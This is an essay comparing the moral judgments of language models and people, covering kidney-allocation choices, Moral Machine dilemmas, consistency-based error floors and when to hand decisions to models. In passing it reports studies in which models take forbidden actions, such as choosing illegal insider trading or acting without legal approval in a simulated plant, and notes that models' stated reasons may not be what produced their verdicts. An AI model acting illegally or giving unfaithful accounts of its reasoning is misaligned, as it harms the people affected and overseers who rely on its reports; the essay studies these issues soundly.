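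The paper is right that people and models can reach the same verdict for different reasons, but so can two people. Its best evidence of a difference between humans and models is the consistent shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong". Even that evidence comes from only five annotators with a broadly Central European background, and the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict.

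Choices can reveal priorities without relying on stated reasons. Dickerson and colleagues used data from 289 people who had chosen between kidney patients aged 30 or 70, who drank rarely or heavily, and who were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These features make eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and the researchers gave all the pairs to eight models. People and models agreed on which two patients had the strongest claims and which two had the weakest. In between, people generally put youth first, while most of the models put light drinking first. (Gemini 1.5 Pro sided with the people, and the paper contradicts itself about the two DeepSeek models.)

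The models also made fewer trade-offs. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health. People usually favoured the younger patient but could prefer an older one if the younger drank heavily and had a history of cancer. In a simpler set of cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, unlike most people.

### Doubt and disagreement

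Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in cases of every kind, but the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less than people did. Other wordings, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", didn't change the overall result. People often change their own answers to close kidney cases, so a coin toss might be the honest choice in many of these cases.

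The researchers could train this reluctance away, though not very usefully. After training on a sample of human decisions, smaller models expressed indecision at an overall rate closer to people's, but mostly in cases where people had been decided.

Researchers at Harvard University found a similar contrast when they asked four models to choose between two things of great moral importance, such as worker safety and environmental protection. According to a media release from Harvard's Ash Center, the models described these choices as difficult, but in nearly 87 per cent of trials all four picked the option associated with worker safety. People in earlier research had chosen roughly at random. The release accuses the models of "shedding crocodile tears". That seems too harsh, because a choice can be painful even when the answer is always the same, as it may be for a doctor who always treats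 the patient with the better chance of survival.

The even split may also reflect disagreement between people rather than each person's doubt, and the same is possible in the repeated kidney cases. This caution also applies to studies based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave such dilemmas to 52 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. They scored each preference by how much more often a judge spares one kind of character than the other. People scored 0.6 for sparing humans over pets, which corresponds to sparing the humans about 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4 scored above 0.9, or more than 95 per cent. It also scored 0.5 for sparing pedestrians over passengers, where people scored only 0.1. Not every preference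 was exaggerated, however. GPT-4o favoured the young over the old by 0.2, compared with 0.5 for people.

If 80 out of 100 people always spare the larger group and the other 20 always spare the smaller one, together they score 0.6, even though each person is completely consistent. A model that scores 0.9 would look extreme compared with these people as a group, but it would be less consistent than any one of them. The high scores therefore show that a model doesn't reproduce the diversity of public opinion, but not that it holds its views more firmly than a person does.

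The same problem affects *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,618 dilemmas from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum. The study put each dilemma to ten models as many times as people had judged it, about 32 on average, and compared the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. For the GPT models, the two differed by an average of 25 percentage points, and by about 34 points where people were almost evenly divided.

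Some of that increase would appear for any judge with a settled view. One who always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 5 points if people split 95 to 5, and by 45 points if they split 55 to 45. The GPT models came closer to the public on the contested dilemmas than that judge would have.

Russo and colleagues also sorted the values in each explanation into 60 categories. The ten values models mentioned most made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2 per cent. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. But this again compares ten models with a crowd of commenters, each of whom may have a few favourite values of their own. The gap was smaller within a single dilemma, where people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46 on a scale where 0 means every mention concerns the same value and higher scores mean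 more variety. Part of that difference may arise because the models read retellings by GPT-4o-mini, while the commenters had read the original posts.

The narrow range can be widened. When the researchers drew sets of values from human explanations of similar dilemmas and told the models to reason from them, agreement with people rose by 64.3 per cent and the variety of values by 13.1 per cent. Without such instructions, though, models may be becoming more decisive. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that an early model, Llama 2 7B, often gave both actions in a dilemma a substantial probability, while GPT-5.1 and other large, recent models usually put nearly all the probability on one action. The paper suggests that training on human preferences has penalised non-committal answers.

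Whether any of this is a fault depends on what the model is for. A researcher who uses one to simulate a survey needs the full spread of opinion, so a model that always gives the majority's answer is useless. An adviser may reasonably have a firm view, but one who presents a contested question as settled misleads people about what others think, even if the advice is good.

### Which public?

In these studies, "the public" usually means Americans or English-speaking internet users. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) made GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models choose among six moral foundations, the original five plus liberty. All the models chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity. According to the paper, this profile roughly matches the morality of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which also supply most of the models' training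 text.

Models also misjudge what people in different countries value. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how an average person in each country would answer questions about six moral concerns, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as Canada and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Asking in local languages such as Arabic and Urdu didn't remove the pattern.

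Estimating what Moroccans value is a factual task, so these errors don't show that the models' own value judgments are worse than a person's. People are bad at this task too, and Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, points out that American liberals and conservatives misread each other's values in predictable ways. The errors matter most when a model is supposed to advise people by their own standards. A chatbot that underestimates how much a patient's family cares about purity or loyalty may confidently give advice that they find offensive.

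Researchers disagree about whether greater capability brings models closer to the public. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared their ratings with those of a representative US sample from a study published in 2015. The models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was widest on loyalty, where one description was of an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the public than smaller, less capable ones.

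Other studies had the opposite result. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that, among models with downloadable weights, the larger ones made choices closer to people's in the Moral Machine dilemmas. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that most models endorse impartial concern for everyone much more strongly than the public does, but larger models endorse it less strongly than small ones.

These results may be compatible. A very small model makes many plain mistakes, so its answers could move closer to the public's as it improves, then reflect different values once it can interpret the questions correctly. Kirgis tested mostly large commercial models, which would be in the later stage. But nobody has shown this, and Kirgis calls his results preliminary. They rest on one survey more than ten years old, and some people may have changed their minds since.

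### Error, culture or better judgment

When a model disagrees with the public, it may be mistaken, may have absorbed the values of a narrow group, or may be judging better than the public does. An agreement score would fall by the same amount in each case, which limits what we can learn from many of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed.

Some differences between models' and people's judgments are easy to explain. A model that condemns shaving an elder as harshly as humiliating him has misread the sentence. It is less clear why models give loyalty so little weight. Kirgis suggests the reason is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train their models to value. If so, millions of users are hearing the priorities of a few companies. That weakens any claim that a model's values represent those of people in general, though it doesn't make the companies' priorities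 wrong, since everyone's values come from somewhere.

Some of the public's preferences in the Moral Machine may be wrong. People preferred to spare physically fit characters over unfit ones (0.2) and high-status characters over low-status ones (0.3). Many people would call both preferences prejudices on reflection, and a model without them would be fairer but score lower on agreement with the public. But departing from these prejudices doesn't guarantee fairness. Claude 3 Opus's answers strongly favoured the unfit (about −0.5) and those of low status (−0.3), which seems just as hard to justify.

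The kidney choices could fit any of the three explanations. A model might give drinking more weight than age because it predicts that heavy drinkers will damage the new kidney sooner, which doctors can check. It might instead be penalizing patients for drinking heavily, and medical records can't show whether that is right.

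## How can moral judgment be measured without assuming the answer?

Medical records can't show whether drinking should count against a patient, so researchers need another standard for grading answers to that question. They have mostly used people's verdicts and ratings, experts' lists, and grades from other models, but using any of these means assuming part of what the test is meant to measure.

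### How each standard assumes an answer

If a benchmark counts the majority's verdict as correct, no machine can beat the majority on it, because every disagreement is scored as an error, even when the machine's judgment is better. Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 papers they surveyed compared models' verdicts with some reference standard, often the answers of online workers. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) objects that such answers describe what people say they would do, and that it takes a further argument to show that anyone ought to do it.

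Even the majority's view can be hard to determine. Suppose a three-person committee must give a kidney to patient A or patient B. Each member will choose A only if they accept both that A's wait counts although A once turned down a kidney, and that a six-year wait outweighs the extra years B would gain. One member accepts both claims, and each of the other two accepts a different one. Each claim then has a two-to-one majority, but two of the three members choose B. A benchmark would therefore mark A as correct if it were built from the committee's reasons, but B if it were built from the verdicts.

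Ratings don't require a fixed answer key, but raters give higher scores to whatever persuades them, including good prose. Expert rubrics have flaws in their wording, and whoever chooses the experts must first decide who judges well.

Model graders might prefer answers that resemble their own. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the moral principles chosen by two leading models were much more alike than those chosen by a model and a person. A grader that gives credit for the reasons it would have chosen therefore favors other models over people. This bias isn't certain, since the two models that helped rewrite the rubrics for Zhu and Lazar didn't gain much more than the others.

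### What "better" could mean

Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, so for them a better judge reaches true verdicts more often. *Metaethical Perspectives* argues that every moral benchmark implicitly assumes that this view is right and that we can know which moral claims are true. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, and the paper concludes that nobody can benchmark ethics.

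Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral truths, but they can still give "better" a meaning. A relativist can call a verdict correct by the standards of a person or a society, so a better judge applies those standards more accurately. An expressivist thinks "that's wrong" expresses disapproval rather than describing a fact. On this view, a better judgment may be one that is better informed or more impartial, though a preference for those qualities is itself an attitude. An error theorist thinks all positive moral claims are false, and can call one judgment better than another only because it serves some purpose other than truth, such as helping people cooperate.

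An anti-realist might also return to opinion polls because, if there are no moral facts, what people accept seems to be the closest measurable thing to ethics. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) grants this but argues that it is irrelevant, because researchers often present findings about social acceptability as findings about ethics.

These positions lead to different error counts from the same data. Suppose again that 60 of 100 people would give the kidney to A and 40 to B. If there is one right answer for everyone, at least 40 of them are wrong. A relativist can say that all 100 are right by their own standards. But if one person's choice depends on which patient the file describes first, a realist and a relativist can agree that something has gone wrong, because almost no one's standards treat that order as relevant. The argument against benchmarks therefore doesn't apply to consistency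 tests, which don't need an answer key.

Snoswell and colleagues would give up on moral ground truth except in extreme cases and ask for what we expect of each other, which is to be reasonable. In their account, a reasonable judge reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. Other people can then predict the judge's behaviour and cooperate with it. This is a sensible aim for a society whose members disagree, but somebody still has to decide where the acceptable range ends. The field has done little to work that out. (The survey counts ten papers that check whether verdicts are reasonable, then describes the question as untouched.)

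### The error floor

If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 per cent chance of getting past the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong. We can know this before the tournament starts, even if we can't tell which forecast is wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method for testing systems whose answers people can't check.

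Demaree-Cotton (2014) applies similar reasoning to moral verdicts in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* If someone would call an act wrong under one wording and acceptable under another, one of those verdicts must be mistaken. Counting such conflicts gives an error floor, the lowest error rate consistent with a judge's inconsistencies, whatever the right answers are.

Take $N$ cases, each in two morally equivalent versions, so that the judge gives $2N$ verdicts. If the verdict flips in a share $f$ of the pairs, each of those $fN$ pairs contains at least one wrong verdict. So

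$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ \frac{fN}{2N}=\frac{f}{2}$$

In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, models changed 24.3 per cent of their verdicts when the story's viewpoint changed. If the two versions of a story were equivalent, at least one verdict in each changed pair was wrong, so at least about 12 per cent of the verdicts across all pairs were wrong.

For repeated yes-or-no answers, suppose a judge sees one case $n$ times and gives their usual answer $m$ times. If the usual answer is right, the other $n-m$ answers are wrong. If it is wrong, then $m$ answers are wrong, which is at least as many. Either way,

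$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ \frac{n-m}{n}$$

which is the share of answers that depart from the usual one. People in the large kidney study departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case, so they were wrong at least 6 to 20 per cent of the time. There is no halving here because this figure already counts single answers, while a flip rate counts pairs.

The method also works when different people see each wording. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, changing "saved" to "die" raised the share of philosophers who chose the gamble by 47 percentage points. At least 47 per cent would therefore have chosen differently under the other wording, which gives an error floor of 23.5 per cent. The 47 per cent is a minimum because people who would switch in opposite directions cancel out, though Demaree-Cotton treats such a difference as the full share of people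 whose verdict depends on the wording. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that experiments that show each wording to different people can't accurately measure the size of framing effects, and they showed the same people both versions.

These calculations rest on several premises:

- The versions are morally equivalent. The viewpoint test also changed the answer labels. If a third of the flips were sensible responses to the new labels, the floor would fall from about 12 to about 8 per cent.
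- The verdicts conflict. "Probably wrong" and "definitely wrong" are different answers, but a judge who gives both hasn't clearly contradicted themselves.
- Only one verdict is right. If two patients have exactly equal claims, choosing A on Monday and B on Friday involves no mistake. This matters for the kidney figures, because people changed their answers more often when their other choices implied a near tie.

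People who change their minds for good reasons also raise the minimum error rate implied by their answers. If there is one right answer, they were wrong before the change, but they may be excellent judges now.

A floor is only a minimum error rate, so we can't use it to rank judges. A model with a floor of 12 per cent might be wrong 13 per cent of the time, while a person with a floor of 6 per cent might be wrong half the time. Even a highly skilled judge can be inconsistent. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human, on 200,000 positions where rotating or mirroring the board can't affect who is winning. On a scale from −1 to 1, the engine's assessment changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. A beginner who would lose to the engine could still see that some of these assessments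 must be wrong.

The premise of a single right answer also affects how to read an alarming recent result. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three simulated jobs. In one, a model monitoring a chemical plant must decide whether to stop a leak without waiting for legal approval. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of seriousness and ran each version 100 times. Sonnet's rate of action differed by 99 percentage points between two paraphrases with the same facts. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points.

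Libert and colleagues deliberately chose dilemmas in which both actions are defensible, so neither of Sonnet's answers to those two paraphrases need be a mistake. Nearly half its answers would have been wrong if only one action were right, but the gap isn't evidence of such an error rate here. It does show arbitrary treatment, since two customers in the same situation could get opposite decisions because of a few words, and that is a good reason not to rely on such a model. The study also had no human participants.

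### Pairs that must get different verdicts

A judge who answers "no" to every question never flips, so their error floor is zero. To detect such a judge, a test also needs pairs of questions whose right answers must differ.

Some of these pairs need almost no moral assumptions. Suppose a researcher asks a judge whether patient A should get the kidney, then swaps the two patients' files and asks again. If there is one kidney and no tie, the right answer must be "yes" once and "no" once. A judge who answers "no" both times has made a mistake, whoever deserves the kidney. If a judge repeats the same answer in a share $s$ of such pairs, at least $s/2$ of their answers are wrong.

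| Judge | Floor on pairs that must match | Floor on pairs that must differ |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 25% |
| Always right | 0% | 0% |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0% |

As the last row shows, adding more of these pairs cannot expose every bad judge. A judge who reverses every right answer is perfectly consistent, and one who always favours the richer patient also passes if the test never varies wealth on its own. Catching these judges requires some agreement about which facts matter.

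*Moral evaluations*, a set of lecture slides by Moore and Gottlieb, presents two versions of a case with different facts. A couple want a child, but the husband is infertile and doesn't know it. In one version, his father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, his father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with full disclosure and everyone's consent. A judge that reacts only to the child's unusual parentage will treat the two versions alike.

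But unlike the exchanged files, this pair depends on the assumption that consent makes a wrong act acceptable. That assumption settles both verdicts, so the test now has a small answer key. People who object to all sperm donation could consistently call both acts wrong and still think the secret one far worse. Asking them which act is worse would be fairer than asking for a yes or no on each.

Libert and colleagues add facts that resolve a dilemma, so that everyone affected prefers the same action and everyone in charge permits it. This lets them identify a correct choice while assuming little. In one scenario, a financial company has told its assistant to send customers a link to the privacy policy, but a customer wants a direct answer. In a resolved version, the company's internal documents contain errors and the customer would rather read the policy online. Sonnet nearly always gave direct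 answers in the original dilemma and often still did in the resolved version. Its score implies that it chose correctly in about 72 per cent of the resolved cases. GPT-5.4 was erratic in the original dilemma but chose correctly in every resolved case. Sonnet would therefore have beaten GPT-5.4 on a test of steadiness alone but lost to it on a test of resolved cases alone.

A weaker requirement is that changing a relevant fact shouldn't move the verdict the wrong way. A shouldn't lose the kidney because A has waited longer, and a defendant shouldn't get bail because of a longer criminal record. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes broke the bail rule. This check doesn't specify the right verdict in any case, but the judge who always answers "no" also passes it. Libert and colleagues admit that their own measures may reward rigid preferences, and they advise against training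 models to score well on them.

### The right answer for the right reasons

Changing the facts of a case can also help show why a judge reached a verdict. Concern about the reasons for a verdict underlies the distinction between moral performance and moral competence, which is central to *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Julia Haas, Sophie Bridgers, Joshua May and colleagues. According to UAB Reporter, they argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well across many situations, such as allocating organs.

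Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) states that nothing in a model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in that answer. Training data also includes the classic dilemmas and the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions, each worded several ways, that a model cannot pass by guessing what the questioner hopes to hear.

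Moral questions also have many dimensions, and context changes which of them matter. A test should vary many details, some relevant and some not, and check that the verdict changes only when the relevant ones do. The remaining obstacle is that norms differ between cultures and between areas of life. Haas and colleagues suggest that addressing this may take a global effort to write tests for particular cultures.

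This plan improves on counting correct verdicts, but it still requires moral assumptions because somebody has to decide which details are relevant. Tests for particular cultures will also depend on human labels again if "acceptable in Morocco" means whatever most Moroccans accept. Still, the plan relies on judgments that are easier to agree on, since people who disagree about when lying is wrong can agree that the day of the week is irrelevant.

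May doesn't think current models have moral competence, though he says future ones might. A student quoted in Moore and Gottlieb's slides asks whether people would pass the same tests, and that is unclear. The judges in the war crimes experiment might fail, since their written reasons left out what seems to have swayed them.

Snoswell and colleagues found that 33 of their 69 papers asked models to justify verdicts, but none checked whether the justifications produced the verdicts. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation should break down under detailed questions. This may catch crude imitations, but a good defence doesn't prove that the reasons came before the verdict. People in the clipboard experiment fluently defended views they had never held. A person can also have a sound intuition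 and defend it badly.

A better check is to change the fact that a judge cites and see whether they can predict their own decision. If someone chooses patient A because of the six-year wait, researchers can ask whether they would still choose A if both patients had waited equally long, then later show them that case. If the prediction is wrong, the judge has misunderstood their own reasons. Researchers can establish this without deciding which patient should get the kidney.

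Snoswell and colleagues also want tests that leave the model to work out what matters. They estimate that whoever writes the usual short case has already done 99 per cent of the model's work. They propose giving models the long, untidy records that a real adviser or agent would have, and checking whether the models notice a moral problem at all. They also want models to recognise when they need more information, which only three of the 69 papers tested. However, they suggest scoring each step of the reasoning against human experts, which again assumes that the experts do those steps well.

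### Other ways to assume less

People and models should answer the same questions in the same format, because the format can reverse a moral judgment. *Moral preference reversals* compares choosing between two acts, rating each act, and "matching", in which people supply the number that would make two options equal. Compared with choosing or rating, matching more often led people to judge directly killing one person to save many as better than indirectly killing one to save a few. If a study compared people's ratings with a model's choices, researchers could easily mistake this effect for a difference between humans and machines. *Metaethical Perspectives* also recommends similar conditions for people and models, and suggests that models need a way to signal that they don't know. Identical tasks make a comparison fairer, but they don't provide a standard for scoring it. Using them also assumes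 that the same words pose the same problem to a tired person and to a model that may have seen the case in training.

An editor could rewrite every answer in plain prose of the same length, and graders could then judge the answers without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote them. This would remove much of the advantage of good writing. It still assumes that the editor preserves the reasons in each answer and that the graders can recognise good reasons, and a bad argument can be appealing even in plain prose.

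**Arguing from a stated theory.** *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) separates two tasks that are often confused in benchmarks. One is to predict $P(j\mid q,\pi)$, the spread of judgments $j$ that a population $\pi$ would give on a question $q$. The other is to reach a verdict and justify it with an argument that follows validly from a moral theory $T$ and the relevant facts. A Kantian can check whether an argument follows from utilitarianism without accepting the theory. Some moral reasoning is therefore almost as easy to mark as a proof, but only where scholars agree on what the theory implies. This kind of test can't show which theory to use, and many people with good judgment don't use one.

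Researchers could measure people's moral judgment against their own considered views. The philosopher John Rawls used the name "reflective equilibrium" for the point at which a person's principles and judgments about cases fit together after repeated adjustment. For example, someone who believes that waiting time should decide who is treated first, but can't accept what this means for a dying child, must change either the principle or the verdict. Researchers could compare people's quick verdicts with the ones they settle on after such a process.

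One way to study moral judgment without an answer key is to compare the values people and models endorse in the abstract with their verdicts on concrete violations. *Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT Lab's overview of moral benchmarks, describes a study by Nunes and colleagues that did this. Abstract values explained 17 to 38 per cent of the variation in people's verdicts, but only 1 to 10 per cent in those of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. This early result suggests that people had an advantage in consistency, though both models are now old, and a person or model can have good reasons for departing from a questionnaire answer.

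Reflective equilibrium assumes that reflection improves a judge's views. It may instead make bad views more consistent, since a thoughtful bigot can bring principles and verdicts into full agreement. The result may also depend on where a person starts and who helps them reflect. For example, conversations with GPT-4o moved people towards whichever theory it argued for. Short periods of reflection don't seem to be enough, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants were just as influenced by framing when they had to stop and think. It is also unclear what a model's considered view would be, because a model can revise its answers during a conversation but normally starts the next one without those revisions.

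People with opposed moral views could agree before the test on what a good answer should consider and what it should ignore. A utilitarian and a Catholic priest may never agree on euthanasia, but both might require an adviser to find out whether relatives are pressuring the patient. Agreeing first prevents either side from writing a rubric that simply rewards its own views. This assumes that the shared criteria are sound and cover enough of what matters. Opponents can share a prejudice, as rival politicians in a slave-owning society might have, and the criteria they agree on may be too easy to meet to separate good judges from average ones.

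### A study that combines these tests

Each method has a different weakness, so a study that used several would be less likely to mislead than any one test. It could start with a panel of 12 people chosen for their moral disagreements, including utilitarians, defenders of strict moral rules, religious believers from several traditions and patients' representatives. They would approve 60 new, unpublished cases about organs, work, family and public policy. Each case would be a file of several pages, with relevant facts scattered among irrelevant ones. Every member would have to accept the requirements for the other versions of a case, but the panel wouldn't need to agree on the verdict in the original. The requirements for the kidney case might be as follows.

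| Version | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Original file | None |
| Reworded, with the patients' labels and order exchanged | Choose the same person |
| Patient B no longer wants a transplant | Choose A |
| Patient A no longer wants a transplant | Choose B |
| The fact that the judge cited no longer favours either patient | Choose as the judge predicted |

The study would test 300 members of the public, 60 people who make such decisions professionally, and the leading models available at the time. Each person would judge 15 cases over five weekly sessions, never seeing two versions of a case in the same week. The last version would come in the fifth session because it depends on an earlier answer. Models would get the same files, answer options and number of attempts, in a new conversation each time. Both people and models could choose a coin toss or ask for more information. The researchers would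 report those replies separately, since neither is a wrong verdict in a contested case.

Researchers should test models at their ordinary settings. Libert and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 chose illegal insider trading in 5.3 per cent of runs at a temperature of zero and 53.3 per cent at 0.6, so a test at zero could badly misrepresent what users get. If researchers combine a model's answers, they should combine people's answers in the same way, for example by comparing the majority verdict from many runs of the model with the majority verdict of a group of people.

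The first two versions would give each judge's minimum error rate in contested cases, and the next two would give the actual error rate in cases that the whole panel considers clear. The last would show how well judges understand their own reasons. If the gap between people and a model varied by about 10 percentage points from case to case, 60 cases would be enough to estimate the average gap to within about 2.5 points.

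In a sixth session, every judge would see their own conflicting verdicts side by side, choose between them and explain the choice. A week later, they would confirm or revise it. The researchers would then count how many of the original verdicts differed from the judge's considered view. Models would get a transcript of their earlier answers, so this is the part of the study where the comparison between humans and models is least equal.

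Editors would rewrite all the explanations in the same plain style, and a second editor would check that no reasons had changed. The panel would grade them blind, using criteria it had published before the study began, and the researchers would report each moral camp's grades separately. Models would grade the same explanations. If the model graders rated the models' explanations 8 points higher than the others, and the panel rated them 3 points higher, the 5-point difference would measure how far the two groups' grading differed, but it wouldn't identify which group was biased.

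If people made fewer errors in the clear versions, departed less often from their considered views and earned better grades from every camp, that would be good evidence that they judge better than models in these cases. The opposite results would favor the models. A mixed result seems more likely. For example, models might be steadier under rewording, while people might be better at noticing the one fact that matters in a long file. The researchers should then publish the scores separately, because averaging them would require another value judgment about how much weight each deserves.

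## Who should decide what if the human advantage shrinks?

A mixed result would still help a hospital, because it can divide the work of a decision among different judges. Somebody has to list the considerations, gather the facts, weigh them, reach a verdict, approve it and hear any appeal. If only the quality of decisions mattered, each stage could go to whoever did it best for the money.

### Who does each stage better?

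| Stage | In the kidney case | Better judge on current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Listing considerations | Noticing that the six-year wait and the extra years of life both count | Models if the case is clearly written; unclear for long, messy files |
| Gathering facts | Finding the date A joined the waiting list | Models, with a person checking |
| Weighing | Deciding whether the wait outweighs the extra years | Neither |
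| Verdict | Choosing A or B | Models where a clear rule gives the answer; otherwise neither |
| Approval | Checking the choice before surgery | Neither; people catch many of a model's errors but accept some |
| Appeal | Looking again after B's family complains | People, though the evidence is thin |

Leading models could produce most of the considerations on a philosopher's list for a neatly presented dilemma, but some older models did worse than the public when Kilov and colleagues mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Nobody has shown that either humans or models weigh considerations better, although models give the same answer more consistently. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applied the law correctly in every version of the car accident case, but that is little evidence of how well they judge cases that no rule settles.

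The best evidence on gathering facts comes from a court in Los Angeles, where companies that have bought old debts sue people, most of whom never reply. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements before a judge grants the claim by default. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 claims the court had granted and found that 4 per cent had defects serious enough to block them entirely. They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that recommends an answer on each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. They had 66 law students review cases with or without it.

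The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements in the study. Unaided students correctly judged whether the last payment was documented and recent enough 78 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the assistant alone and 88 per cent for students using it. Students using the assistant also worked about a quarter faster. Court staff might gain more from the assistant, because the unaided students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, but staff also have experience the students lacked.

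The same experiment tested a kind of approval, since the students made the final decisions. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone had avoided. They could check a recommendation against the quoted passage, which is harder to do with a value judgment. For example, a quotation that proves when patient A joined the list doesn't show whether the wait should count for more than B's extra years.

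*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on appeals over public contracts. The models did well enough on the knowledge test, but none passed the practical written part. They included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, so the result may not hold for the newer models of late 2026. But even a model that could pass might repeat its own mistake, which is a more lasting reason not to send it appeals against its own decisions.

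### A rule for choosing the judge

If a judge errs at rate $e$, an error costs $L$, and each judgment costs $c$, the expected cost of a case is

$$eL + c$$

and the case should go to the judge with the lower total. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) uses the same ingredients to decide which tasks a machine should pass to a human operator. It also lets the operator's performance depend on workload, so passing on too many tasks can defeat the purpose.

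Suppose a caseworker at a housing office gets 8 per cent of eviction decisions wrong and costs 30 dollars a case, while a model gets 10 per cent wrong and costs 1 dollar. The caseworker is worth the extra 29 dollars if an error costs more than 29/0.02, or 1,450 dollars. (The 30 dollars should include the value of whatever else the caseworker could have been doing, which is how comparative advantage enters the rule.)

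Who should decide depends heavily on whether mistakes can be undone. Say a wrongful eviction costs 10,000 dollars if it stands and 500 if somebody reverses it in time. If appeals reverse 95 per cent of the errors, the average error costs 975 dollars, and the model should decide. If the family always loses its home before anyone reviews the decision, every error costs 10,000 dollars, and the caseworker should decide. A person should also decide who receives a donated kidney, because a transplant can't be undone.

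If the harm from mistakes adds up from case to case, only the expected error rate matters, however unsure we are of it. But one model may decide every case, so if its error rate is higher than expected, all the extra mistakes happen together.

Suppose the office handles 10,000 cases a year and every victim of an error appeals, but the appeals staff can reverse only 900 errors a year. The model's error rate is probably 4 per cent, but there is a one-in-four chance that it is 12 per cent. Its expected rate is therefore 6 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the caseworkers. The caseworkers make about 800 errors a year, all of which the appeals staff can reverse. The model makes either 400 or 1,200, and if it makes 1,200, 300 families lose their homes permanently. With the costs above, using the caseworkers costs about 700,000 dollars a year, while using the model costs about 1.02 million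 on average, even though we expect it to make fewer errors. If the appeals staff could reverse every error, using the model would cost only 310,000 dollars on average.

An office can also decide case by case whether a model or a person should judge. *Careful Judge* (2026) tests a method that lets a model handle the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person, to keep the overall error rate within a chosen target. In one set of tests on 1,437 requests to a robot, a small model with a 5 per cent error target passed on 60 to 75 per cent of the cases. A stronger model would presumably pass on fewer. But the experiment used the benchmark's own answers in place of a person's, so it counted every case passed on as correct. People who erred 8 per cent of the time would miss the 5 per cent target even if they judged every case.

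On contested moral questions, nobody knows $e$, and the error floor gives only its minimum. People with different values will also disagree about $L$, for example about how much worse it is to evict a family wrongly than to leave a landlord unpaid. An office could try the rule with several plausible numbers for $e$ and $L$, and rely on it only where the choice of judge stays the same.

### Five people, or one model five times

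People who judge worse than a model one at a time may still beat it as a group. Suppose five people each choose the wrong one of two options 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them err, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{5-k}\approx 0.058$$

So the group errs 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single model. We could also take a majority vote over five answers from the model, but how much that helps depends on whether it makes the same errors each time.

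| Five votes from | Error rate of one vote | Error rate of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| People with independent errors | 20% | 5.8% |
| People who share half their errors | 20% | 11.0% |
| A model that errs afresh each time | 10% | 0.9% |
| A model that repeats its errors | 10% | 10% |

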